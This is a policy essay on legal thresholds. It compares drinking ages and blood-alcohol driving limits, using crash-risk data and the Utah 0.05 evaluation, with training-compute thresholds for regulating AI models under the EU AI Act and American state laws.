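Later American data are more mixed. DeSimone, in *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, found no statistically significant jump in road deaths over the whole period studied, although there was a clear one after 2010, and the jump in suicides had shrunk since the financial crisis. But a natural experiment with cannabis is consistent with the older results. *Changes in Youth Cannabis Use* found that after Quebec raised its minimum age for cannabis from 18 to 21, the share of 18- to 20-year-olds using it fell by 16.4 percentage points relative to the trend in other provinces. The share of 15- to 17-year-olds using it, who had never had legal access, did not change significantly.

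A legal line can therefore create a jump in behavior without any jump in development. The jump in deaths at 21 could make that age look like a natural boundary to someone who didn't know the law. It would probably move if legislators changed the drinking age, so it is no evidence that 21 is a better choice than 20. The case for a high drinking age depends on how many deaths easier access causes, and those deaths have to be weighed against the pleasure many young people would get from drinking safely.

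Carpenter and Dobkin roughly estimate that each drink an 18- to 20-year-old buys would cost the drinker about $15 in risk of injury and death, and other people another $2.63. About 85 percent of the harm falls on the drinker. American law forbids a 19-year-old to buy a beer mostly for her own good, though it lets her marry, sign contracts and join the army.

### Ruling the averagely competent

Many philosophers think paternalism is acceptable toward children but usually not toward adults. The standard explanation is that age stands in for competence. John Locke thought that people are born free in the same sense as they are born rational, and that they gain the use of both with age. David Archard argues that denying children rights merely because they are young would be as arbitrary as denying rights to people who are short or have fewer hairs than average. On his account, the denial rests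 on an alleged link between age and a relevant competence.

In 1979, the philosopher and bioethicist Daniel Wikler saw a problem with letting people of average intelligence overrule people with mild intellectual disabilities on the grounds of greater competence. The same grounds would seem to let the highly gifted overrule people of average intelligence. Age limits raise the same problem. A father may judge risk better than his 15-year-old daughter, but a good actuary judges risk better than the father, and nobody thinks the actuary may make the father's decisions for him.

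The usual reply, which Wikler himself considered, is that competence matters only up to a sufficient level. People with enough foresight and self-control to run an ordinary life are equally entitled to make their own decisions, and any further ability gives them no authority over others. John Rawls used a similar idea to explain how people can be moral equals even though the trait that makes them so comes in degrees. He compared them to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are closer to the center.

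The law still needs a minimum level of competence, and that level depends partly on how society arranges things. If every lease ran to ninety pages of legal jargon, many people who now manage well would fall below the level needed to rent an apartment. Lawmakers can lower that level by requiring contracts in plain language.

Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, argues that no threshold of competence will separate adults from older adolescents. A level low enough to include nearly every adult also includes most people between 14 and 18. Raising it to exclude the teenagers would also exclude a great many adults, since plenty of adults take foolish risks and act on impulse. Franklin-Hall quotes the psychologist David Moshman, who knew of no kind of knowledge that is routine in adults but rare in adolescents. The argument rests on this overlap, not on vagueness. Franklin-Hall accepts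 that people often have to make practical decisions about where to divide a continuum, but thinks these two groups overlap too much for any division to separate them.

Defenders of the proxy can answer that using age is still more practical than testing everyone. Franklin-Hall replies that liberals would never restrict basic freedoms by race or sex because of such a weak correlation. He also considers the idea that the limit is deliberately set at 18 to allow for the slowest normal developers. That caution fits poorly with the usual liberal view of mistakes. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought it better for ten men to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. At that ratio, the error-cost rule would free any age group in which more than one person in eleven was competent.

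Franklin-Hall concludes that the stage of life matters in itself. On this view, respecting people's autonomy mainly means letting them decide what kind of life to lead, including their work, family and values. Losing control over these choices interrupts a life that an adult is already leading. An adolescent is still preparing for that life and will automatically get full authority over it within a few years. Parents may therefore hold a 16-year-old to a higher standard than a 22-year-old, even if they admit the 16-year-old is more mature.

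This permission covers only restrictions that are likely to benefit the young person and that leave her with a good range of options as an adult. Parents may stop a teenager from leaving school to become a professional athlete, but forcing her to carry a pregnancy to term would probably be wrong. Franklin-Hall would also treat a minimally competent teenager with a very short life expectancy as an adult sooner than her peers, because she is not at the beginning of her life.

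The argument explains why a birthday seems a less insulting test than race or sex, which is hard to explain on the proxy view. Everyone who lives long enough is restricted for the same years and then outgrows the restriction. The argument is less helpful for age limits that protect other people. The voting age isn't meant to protect 17-year-olds, and a bad driver's stage of life doesn't matter to a pedestrian. For those limits, lawmakers still need evidence about competence and harm.

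The argument also doesn't show that the age should be 18. Franklin-Hall thinks we should stop looking for a natural boundary between childhood and adulthood and accept that the age of majority is largely a convention, which each society can set to suit its schools and economy. A society can't postpone adulthood indefinitely, because people need time to choose a career and have children. The age should also fit with the society's other institutions. For example, Franklin-Hall says it seems unfair to draft people into the army before they can vote. A similar argument led the United States to adopt 18.

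## Alcohol limits: setting a number from a risk curve

Blood alcohol is a better proxy for dangerous driving than age is for a particular teenager's self-control, because police can measure it in minutes and researchers have estimated how crash risk rises with it. Legislators still disagree about where to set the limit.

### From "under the influence" to a number

Early drunk-driving laws used a standard: they made it a crime to drive under the influence of alcohol, which officers had to judge from sobriety tests and their own experience. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, dates the first breathalyzers to 1956. Once a quick, objective measurement was available, states began to pass *per se* laws, which make it an offense to drive at or above a certain blood alcohol concentration (BAC), so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the driver was impaired. A BAC of 0.08 percent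 means 0.08 grams of alcohol in 100 milliliters of blood, which Europeans usually write as 80 milligrams.

The first American limits were about 0.15, and by the 1980s 0.10 was common. Utah moved to 0.08 in 1983. In 2000 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that didn't adopt 0.08, and by 2004 they all had. A driver at 0.12, who would have been under the earliest limits, was then 50 percent over. *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 14 American studies in which the change from 0.10 to 0.08 reduced alcohol-related crashes, injuries or deaths by 5 to 16 percent.

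Many other countries set lower limits. Insurance Journal (2011) lists limits of 0.05 in Germany, 0.03 in Japan and 0.02 in Sweden. In 2017 an official of the US National Transportation Safety Board told Utah legislators that a hundred countries had limits of 0.05 or below.

### How crash risk rises with alcohol

The evidence goes back to a 1964 study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, by Robert Borkenstein and colleagues. The study linked even moderate drinking to more crashes and found that the risk grew rapidly from 0.10 upward. Apsler (1999) cites these findings as a main reason for lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08.

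Later researchers refined the method. Compton and Berning (2015), in *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, describe a study in Virginia Beach, Virginia, in which teams went to crashes at all hours for 20 months and asked the drivers for breath samples. A week after each crash, they returned to the same place at the same time of day and tested two drivers going the same way for every driver who had crashed. If alcohol made no difference to crashes, it should have been equally common in both groups. The study estimated these risks, relative to a driver with no alcohol:

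| BAC (percent) | Relative risk, adjusted for age and gender | Relative risk, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 0.05 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| 0.07 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| 0.08 | 3.93 | 3.98 |
| 0.09 | 4.73 | 4.83 |
| 0.10 | 5.64 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 12.18 | 12.82 |

The risk curve has no break at any legal limit. The adjusted risk rises by 22 percent between 0.07 and 0.08, and by 20 percent between 0.08 and 0.09. The curve is smooth partly because the researchers fitted an equation that can only produce smooth curves. Only 18 of the drivers who crashed had a BAC between 0.05 and 0.08, too few to reveal a small jump. Still, there is no obvious reason why alcohol's effect on the body should jump at a limit that legislators chose.

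The equation also gives a driver at 0.01 about half the risk of a sober driver. That little alcohol is unlikely to improve anyone's driving, so people who drive after drinking very little may be more careful than average, or the equation may fit badly at that end. In the raw counts, drivers with some alcohol but less than 0.05 did not differ significantly from sober ones.

An earlier study by Richard Blomberg and colleagues, *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving*, used the same design for 2,871 crashes in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Its adjusted estimates are lower, at 1.38 for a BAC of 0.05 and 2.69 for 0.08. The estimates also depend on the choice of equation. For a BAC of 0.10, Compton and Berning compare their estimate of 5.64 with 2.66 from Blomberg's model. The second figure is slightly below Blomberg's adjusted estimate for 0.08, so it must come from a different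 version of the model. Compton and Berning consider the studies broadly consistent because most of the differences are within the margin of error.

The estimated risk also depends on which crashes a study counts. Only 15 of the 2,682 crashes in Virginia Beach killed anyone, and the researchers left out drivers too drunk to consent. The safety board's official told Utah legislators that drivers with blood alcohol levels between 0.05 and 0.08 are seven times as likely as sober drivers to be in a fatal single-vehicle crash.

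### What a lower limit catches

The Virginia Beach counts show roughly whom a change from 0.08 to 0.05 would affect. Among 3,353 drivers who had crashed, 95 were over the 0.08 limit and another 18 were between 0.05 and 0.08. Among 6,868 drivers who hadn't crashed, 26 were over 0.08 and another 23 were between the two limits. Lowering the limit would have increased the number of drivers over it by 19 percent in the crash group and 88 percent in the other group. Drivers between the two limits were slightly more common in the crash group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

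A legislator still has to decide how much extra risk is too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sober drive home carries an expected crash cost of *c*, and that driving is worth *v* more to the driver than taking a taxi. If alcohol multiplies the risk by *R*, it adds (*R* − 1)*c* to the expected cost. A version of the error-cost rule from the forklift example then forbids the trip when

*R* > 1 + *v*/*c*

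If *c* is $1 and driving is worth an extra $1, the law should forbid trips with more than twice the sober risk, which puts the limit just under 0.05 on the adjusted Virginia Beach curve. If driving is worth an extra $2, the limit falls between 0.06 and 0.07, and at an extra $3 it is just above 0.08. People who agree on the whole curve can therefore defend different limits if they disagree about the value of a trip or the cost of a crash.

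Opponents of Utah's law argued that people accept similar risks elsewhere. A representative of the state's criminal defense lawyers pointed out that legislators could save lives by setting a 35-mile-per-hour speed limit but don't. According to Route Fifty's *The Strict Drunk Driving Law That Could Become a Model* (2022), the American Beverage Institute, an industry group, claimed that drivers over 65 or on a hands-free phone are more impaired than someone at 0.05. Even if the comparison were accurate, drivers can't change their age, but they can skip the last drink or call a taxi.

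Unlike the case for a drinking age of 21, the case for an alcohol limit for drivers is not mostly paternalistic. The Nation's Health reports a study which found that fatal crashes involving BACs below 0.08 more often killed other people than the drinking driver.

The counts also leave out deterrence. Supporters of a 0.05 limit expect it to deter people at every blood alcohol level from driving after drinking, including those who would otherwise have driven home at 0.15. If they are right, most of the benefit comes from drivers who were already over the old limit.

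### Utah moves its limit to 0.05

Utah was the first state to adopt a blood alcohol limit of 0.05. The governor signed the law in March 2017, and it took effect on December 30, 2018. Thomas and colleagues evaluated it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and found that fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8 percent in Utah between 2016 and 2019, and by 5.6 percent in the rest of the country. The rate fell less in neighboring Colorado and Nevada than in Utah, and it rose in Arizona.

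The evaluation also found little sign of the harms opponents had predicted. Police made 8,512 arrests for exceeding the adult limit in 2019, compared with 8,828 in 2016. Alcohol sales and tourism kept growing. In a 2019 survey, 22 percent of drinkers said they had changed their behavior, most often by arranging another way home.

It is much less clear how many crashes the law prevented. Fatal crashes fell by 34, from 259 to 225. By the evaluation's estimates, those with a driver at 0.05 or above fell from about 51 to 41, so roughly two-thirds of the drop was in crashes where no driver had reached even the new limit.

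The figures for crashes of all kinds raise the same doubt. In 2019 Utah had about 22 fewer crashes per 100 million miles than expected from earlier trends. Yet in 2016 police recorded only about three crashes per 100 million miles in which a driver tested positive for alcohol. Police miss some drinking drivers, but they are very unlikely to have missed enough to explain the gap. Something else was probably making Utah's roads safer at the same time.

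The timing is also odd. During the 21 months before the law took effect, the recorded share of crash-involved drivers at 0.05 or above was about 23 percent lower than predicted, and it was about the same afterward. News coverage may have changed behavior early, since 27 percent of drinkers surveyed in 2018 already believed the limit was 0.05. But the crash figures are uncertain, because 97 percent of drivers in crashes had no recorded BAC.

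The gains may not have lasted. The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) reported that the rate of alcohol-related deaths rose again in 2020 and 2021. The Utah Highway Safety Office's *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) shows further increases in 2022 and a fall in 2023. The pandemic disrupted driving during part of this period, so the rise doesn't prove that the law failed. The evidence is consistent with a modest benefit and few visible drawbacks, which may be enough to justify the change. But the evidence can't show that 0.05 is a better limit than 0.06.

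*0.05 BAC Per Se* (2026), part of a campaign by the American motoring organization AAA, expresses more confidence, urging states to adopt a 0.05 limit and estimating that this could save 1,302 lives nationally.

### Just above and just below 0.08

Hansen studied a different effect of the limit, using breath tests from Washington State between 1999 and 2007. A driver who tests at 0.081 is not meaningfully more dangerous than one who tests at 0.079, but only the first faces the penalties for drunk driving. Drivers can't control their BAC to the third decimal place, so chance largely determines which side of the limit they fall on. Hansen found no unusual cluster of results just below the limit, and the drivers on either side were similar in age, sex, race and previous record.

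About 10 percent of drivers who tested just below the 0.08 limit were tested again for drunk driving, or refused a test, within four years. Being just above the limit lowered that share by about 2 percentage points, which Hansen reports as a 17 percent reduction. Washington's penalties are harsher from 0.15, where the minimum jail time for a first offense rises from one day to two. Being just above 0.15 lowered reoffending by roughly another percentage point. The effects continued after most license suspensions had ended, so Hansen attributes them mainly to deterrence.

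As with the drinking age, a legal line produced a jump in behavior where the underlying facts changed smoothly. The jump shows that the penalties deterred people who received them, but not that 0.08 was the right place to set the line, because the same penalties would presumably also have deterred a driver at 0.079. The comparison also leaves out people who never drove drunk because they feared the penalties.

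In the abstract of his working paper, Hansen also concluded that lowering the limit to 0.05 would save relatively few lives, and that penalties that rose steadily with BAC would do more to deter the drivers most likely to kill someone. He left this out of the published abstract. His proposal for rising penalties is close to Kolber's case for smooth laws. Forty-two states already do this in part, by adding penalties at a higher threshold between 0.15 and 0.20.

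### Lower limits for some drivers

Washington's limit is 0.04 for commercial drivers and 0.02 for people under 21. The trip-cost formula suggests why limits might differ between drivers. If a crash in a loaded truck costs five times as much, *c* rises from $1 to $5. With *v* still at $3, the limit drops from just above 0.08 to 0.04. The exact match with Washington's number is a coincidence, since the figures are invented, but the limit should be lower whenever the vehicle can do more damage.

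The risk curve is steeper for young drivers. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* reanalyzed the Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale data and found that alcohol raised crash risk for drivers under 21 by more than the separate effects of youth and drinking would predict. One likely reason is that novices are less skilled at avoiding crashes. If so, age is again a proxy, here for inexperience, and it misses a 30-year-old who has just passed the driving test.

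British proposals would set a lower limit for new drivers. England and Wales still have a general limit of 80 milligrams, which Autocar dates to 1967. Scotland reduced its limit to 50 in 2014, and in January 2026 the British government proposed that England and Wales match it, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Road Safety Strategy plans to reduce drink-drive limit* (2026). Harpers' *Drinkaware welcomes proposals for stricter drink driving legislation* (2026) gives a proposed limit of 20 milligrams for new and professional drivers, but Autocar reported a limit of zero for newly qualified drivers. Northern Ireland is planning similar reductions, according to GB News' *Labour overhaul drink-driving rules as motorists could face one-pint limit*.

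The change for England and Wales was still in dispute in the autumn. Irving (2026), who runs two pubs in and around Carlisle, argued in *Drink-drive limit cut is not the answer to safer roads* that it would hurt rural pubs and that tougher enforcement would prevent more casualties. Enforcement matters, because a lower limit deters few people if they never expect a test, but a government can lower the limit and test more drivers too.

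### Measurement errors and impaired drivers below the limit

A precise limit needs a rule for handling measurement error. Washington takes two breath samples and uses the lower result, so a driver who tests at 0.082 and then 0.079 is under the limit. If a driver's true level is exactly at the limit, and each reading is independently as likely to be too high as too low, both readings will be too high a quarter of the time. Using the lower result protects some innocent drivers but lets some guilty ones go, so the rule, like the limit itself, depends on a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is.

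A person's BAC can keep rising after the last drink, so a driver might claim to have been under the limit on the road and over it only at the police station. Utah's statute prevents this argument by making it an offense to drive either with a BAC of 0.05 or higher or with enough alcohol in the body that a later test shows that level.

The same statute also keeps the old standard, which separately forbids driving under the influence of alcohol, drugs or both to a degree that makes a person incapable of driving safely. An officer can therefore arrest someone who is weaving across the road with a BAC of 0.04. In 2016, when Utah's general limit was still 0.08, the state recorded 228 arrests of people with BACs from 0.05 to just under 0.08, and another 116 below 0.05. Some were probably under 21 or had taken other drugs, but the figures show that a BAC below the general limit didn't rule out arrest.

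Officers also use judgment before the test. In Utah, they need reasonable suspicion to investigate someone, usually based on how the person drives or behaves, and probable cause to make an arrest. The state told residents that officers would keep making arrests for observed impairment after the limit changed. That may help explain why the lower limit didn't lead to a large increase in arrests.

The fallback standard corrects underinclusion by letting a court convict a dangerous driver who is below the limit. It doesn't correct overinclusion, because an experienced drinker who is over the limit can be convicted even if she proves that she drove perfectly. A legislature could allow that defense by making the number a rebuttable presumption of impairment. Many drivers over the limit would then have a reason to contest the charge, and courts would again have to decide case by case who had been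 fit to drive.

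## Compute thresholds: setting a number for AI models before the harm is known

Lawmakers who want to regulate powerful AI models have nothing like the decades of crash records that officials can consult when setting an alcohol limit, because the disasters they most want to prevent mostly haven't happened. They usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for risk. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps such as a multiplication. The European Union's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and California's is ten times higher.

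### Counting the operations

For many large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

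A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the EU's threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ and be just over, though users would probably not notice the difference.

A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the time they run. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and average 40 percent of that speed, together they perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

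The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. This is much less precise than a breath test, but Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think the exact method of estimating compute matters little, because the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, it grows by 30 percent in a little over two months.

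The rules on which operations count matter more. The EU's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, and the European Commission asks developers to include nearly everything that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer has one model write 100 practice examples and trains another on the best ten, the compute used to write all 100 counts (unless the examples are publicly available). Safety tests don't count, because they don't make the model more capable. Failed experiments don't count either, even if the developer's staff learned a lot from them.

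### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models to examine more closely. Developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists, and its number of users isn't known until after release. The calculation takes little work, and a company that rents out chips could check the total without learning how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies and universities. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which is less of a concern.

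The link between compute and danger has several steps. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and people rely on them more, so their failures can do more harm. The evidence is strong for the first step and weaker for the later ones. Nobody has a risk curve for AI models like the Virginia Beach curve for drinking drivers.

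### The European presumption

The EU uses two compute thresholds to apply its AI Act. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, helps identify "general-purpose" models, whose developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This threshold comes from the European Commission's guidelines and is only an indication. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold can be if it is unusually versatile. The Commission changed the number after a public consultation. Several of the small models it had first used as examples came from academic and nonprofit groups, and it decided they weren't typical of what the Act should cover.

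The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer that releases its model under an open-source license also loses an exemption from some paperwork. In Kolber's terms the law is bumpy, because all these consequences begin at the same point.

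The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, counting from when the model crosses the threshold or when it becomes clear that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out what happens next. A developer may argue in its notification that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. This makes the threshold a rebuttable presumption, but the European Commission has made it hard to rebut:

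- The developer has to supply the evidence, such as results on standard tests.
- The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.
- Safeguards are no defense. A developer can't escape the duty to reduce risks by showing that it has reduced them.

A rebuttable presumption is more practical for AI models above a compute threshold than for drunk driving, because few companies can afford to train such models, and those companies employ people who can run the tests.

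The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) urges it to designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, partly because of the kind of data the model takes in and produces. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose, which is doubtful, because its guidelines identify such models mainly by whether they produce language, images or video. A lower threshold for biology would have been simpler. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and ESM3 exceeded it.

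The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can examine models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### American thresholds

Biden's order set its general threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers training models above it had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the order still showed that governments can run a reporting system based on compute, though it did not show how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to cheat.

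California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ and adds a revenue threshold. Every developer with a model above 10²⁶ must publish some information about the model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same two figures.

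The revenue test addresses a problem that Heim and Koessler foresaw. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold, and the duties are harder for them to meet than for large companies. But revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to meet the duties and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A company with $400 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the heavier duties.

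California's compute figure is part of a definition, so a developer can't avoid coverage by arguing that its model is harmless, and a model trained with slightly less compute is not covered. California has less need than Europe to allow that argument, because its threshold is ten times higher and the duties above it are lighter.

### A fixed number and a moving frontier

European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ in 2023, when it was close to the most compute anyone had used to train a model. The largest training runs soon went well beyond it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts without this commercial motive, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) records the same request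 from independent experts who had helped to draft the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

Under Article 51, the Commission can change the figure without a new law, through a "delegated act", when technical progress makes that necessary. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law that simplified other parts of the Act, left the number unchanged, and the official text still gave 10²⁵ in late November.

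Heim and Koessler point out reasons both to raise the threshold over time and to lower it. Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, so if lawmakers fear a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, they should lower the threshold to keep covering the models that have it. Lawmakers who want to watch only the most advanced models should raise it as the largest training runs grow.

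Suppose that the largest runs grow fourfold each year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, which is an assumption chosen for illustration. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 would then have to move as follows:

| End of year | To keep pace with the largest models | To keep catching the same ability |
|---|---|---|
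| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After three years, the two figures differ by a factor of more than 1,700. Disagreements over where to set an alcohol limit are tiny by comparison, because how a given amount of alcohol affects a driver doesn't change from year to year.

The wording of the AI Act supports the first column. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this is not a fixed level. So the legal standard rises every year while the compute threshold stays the same. A developer whose model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2026 should have a good chance of rebutting the presumption, since the leading models are well ahead of it. But the Act describes successful rebuttals as exceptions. If the developers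 of most newly covered models could make the same argument, the Commission would be assessing models one by one to avoid changing the threshold.

There is also a case for keeping the threshold fixed, since a model that could help a criminal attack a power company doesn't become harmless when a competitor releases a better one. But defenders can use the better model too, and Heim and Koessler list society's growing ability to cope with attacks among the reasons to raise a threshold. That ability will grow at different rates in different fields, such as computer security and biology.

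In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the Commission's research service that Heim also worked on, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) favor a threshold that follows the frontier. They think using compute to track a fixed level of ability gets harder as methods improve, and that a threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. According to Ansari, they recommend 10²⁶ FLOP and regular reviews.

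Lawmakers could replace the fixed compute threshold with a relative definition, such as "the 20 most advanced models". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier similarly, as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Such definitions never go out of date, but a company can't know in advance whether it will be covered, because that depends on what its rivals release. With a fixed number, it can know before it buys the chips. A number that rose each year on a published schedule would keep most of that advantage, as long as compute growth stayed fairly close to the forecast.

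### Is compute too poor a proxy?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's view that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Much of the risk depends on how people use a model. Hooker also warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker has found real difficulties but misjudges what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for a model's abilities and an even cruder one for the harm it might do, so they think it should serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would bring a model to the government's attention and trigger tests, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They accept precautions based on compute alone if the developer can drop those precautions once they prove unnecessary.

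Under the error-cost rule from the forklift example, if missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as putting a harmless one through needless tests, the law should cover any level of compute at which more than 1 percent of models are dangerous. If the law's duties were ten times as burdensome, the figure would rise to about 9 percent. This reply may therefore justify using a poor proxy for a filter with mild consequences, where many false alarms are acceptable, but the same proxy would be a bad basis for a ban.

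Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous at any level of compute, so the rule can't produce a number. It does suggest that the first European threshold should have been low, because people knew so little in 2023. It also shows that calling the threshold a filter justifies catching harmless models but not missing dangerous ones, since the government may never examine those. Hooker's objection is strongest for these missed models, and much of the work since has examined how a capable model can stay under the threshold.

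### Staying under the line

Ansari describes four techniques identified by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model (train it further for a particular purpose), reuse parts of other models, expand a small trained model into a larger one, or use much more compute than usual when the finished model answers questions. The European counting rules partly address the first three. A developer that builds on existing parameters must count the compute used to train them, so it can't reset the total by starting from an old model.

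Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a smaller model on the output of a large "parent" model, and the smaller model may acquire much of the parent's ability. Under the European Commission's rules, the compute used to train the parent doesn't count toward the smaller model's total. Suppose a parent with 500 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens for a model with 20 billion. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the smaller model on it takes about 2.4 × 10²³ more. The total is less than a quarter of the threshold, even if the parent's own training compute was far above it.

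If the parent's compute were included, any small model distilled from a leading one to run on a phone would be over the threshold, however little it could do. Excluding it is probably the lesser mistake, because a distilled model that matched the most advanced models would still meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. But the threshold would not catch that model, so the Commission or its scientific advisers would have to notice it.

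When a different company modifies a model after its release, the European Commission treats that company as the new developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A relative threshold makes sense because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. But few modifications come near it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1 percent of the main training run's compute in most cases, and at no more than about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. A modification that uses little compute can still matter a great deal, since they also cited estimates that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

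The Commission reasons that the original developer can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is plausible when the developer still controls the model and can see what customers do with it, but much less so when anyone can download the model and retrain it in private.

Some of these figures are becoming outdated. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, partly because later training used so little compute. Over the next year, developers began to release "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from later stages of training and from working through a problem at length before they answer. Erben and colleagues then recommended counting all the computation that directly changes a model's parameters, and said their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

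Every compute threshold also depends on developers counting honestly. Police administer breathalyzer tests themselves, but Ansari finds that governments rely on companies' own compute figures and have no independent way to check them. Heim and Koessler point out that chip-rental companies could verify the totals, but they don't do so now. Such checks also wouldn't help with a developer that owns its chips or divides its training among several suppliers.

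### Compute spent after training

The fourth technique is the hardest to fit into a training threshold. A developer can have a model try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or reason for much longer before replying. Ansari suggests that a model doing this extra work might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach an ability that would take 10²⁶ in a model that answers at once. He finds that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counts compute used after training.

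Defenders of the thresholds have a partial answer. A developer pays for extra computation at the time of use with every question but pays for training only once, so one with millions of customers still has good reason to train a large model. The extra computation also improves large models, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that were trained heavily. A threshold can therefore remain more reliable for identifying the leading 10 or 20 models than for identifying every model with a certain dangerous skill. Ansari himself would keep training thresholds to screen models but would add rules for what happens afterward.

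Counting the compute used to run a model as well would not be a good fix. The developer can't know before release how much of it customers will buy, so this would remove one of the main reasons for choosing compute. Two customers can also use the same model very differently. One may ask it a single question, while the other runs it for a week with a browser, a long-term memory and access to the company's bank account. The training compute is the same in both cases, so a law that distinguishes between them has to measure something about the system each customer has built.

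## Writing a test of agency for AI systems

Suppose three companies build products on the same AI model. One sells a chatbot with no tools, which can only write replies. Another sells a coding agent. When a programmer gives it a bug report, it works out a fix but asks her to approve each command before running it. The third sells a shopping agent that keeps track of what a household is running out of and buys more without asking. A compute threshold covers all three products or none, so a legislator who wants to apply a rule to the shopping agent but not to the chatbot needs a different test.

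### "Varying levels of autonomy"

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveys eleven legal and policy frameworks and finds similar wording in the OECD's definition and in guidance from NIST, the American standards agency.

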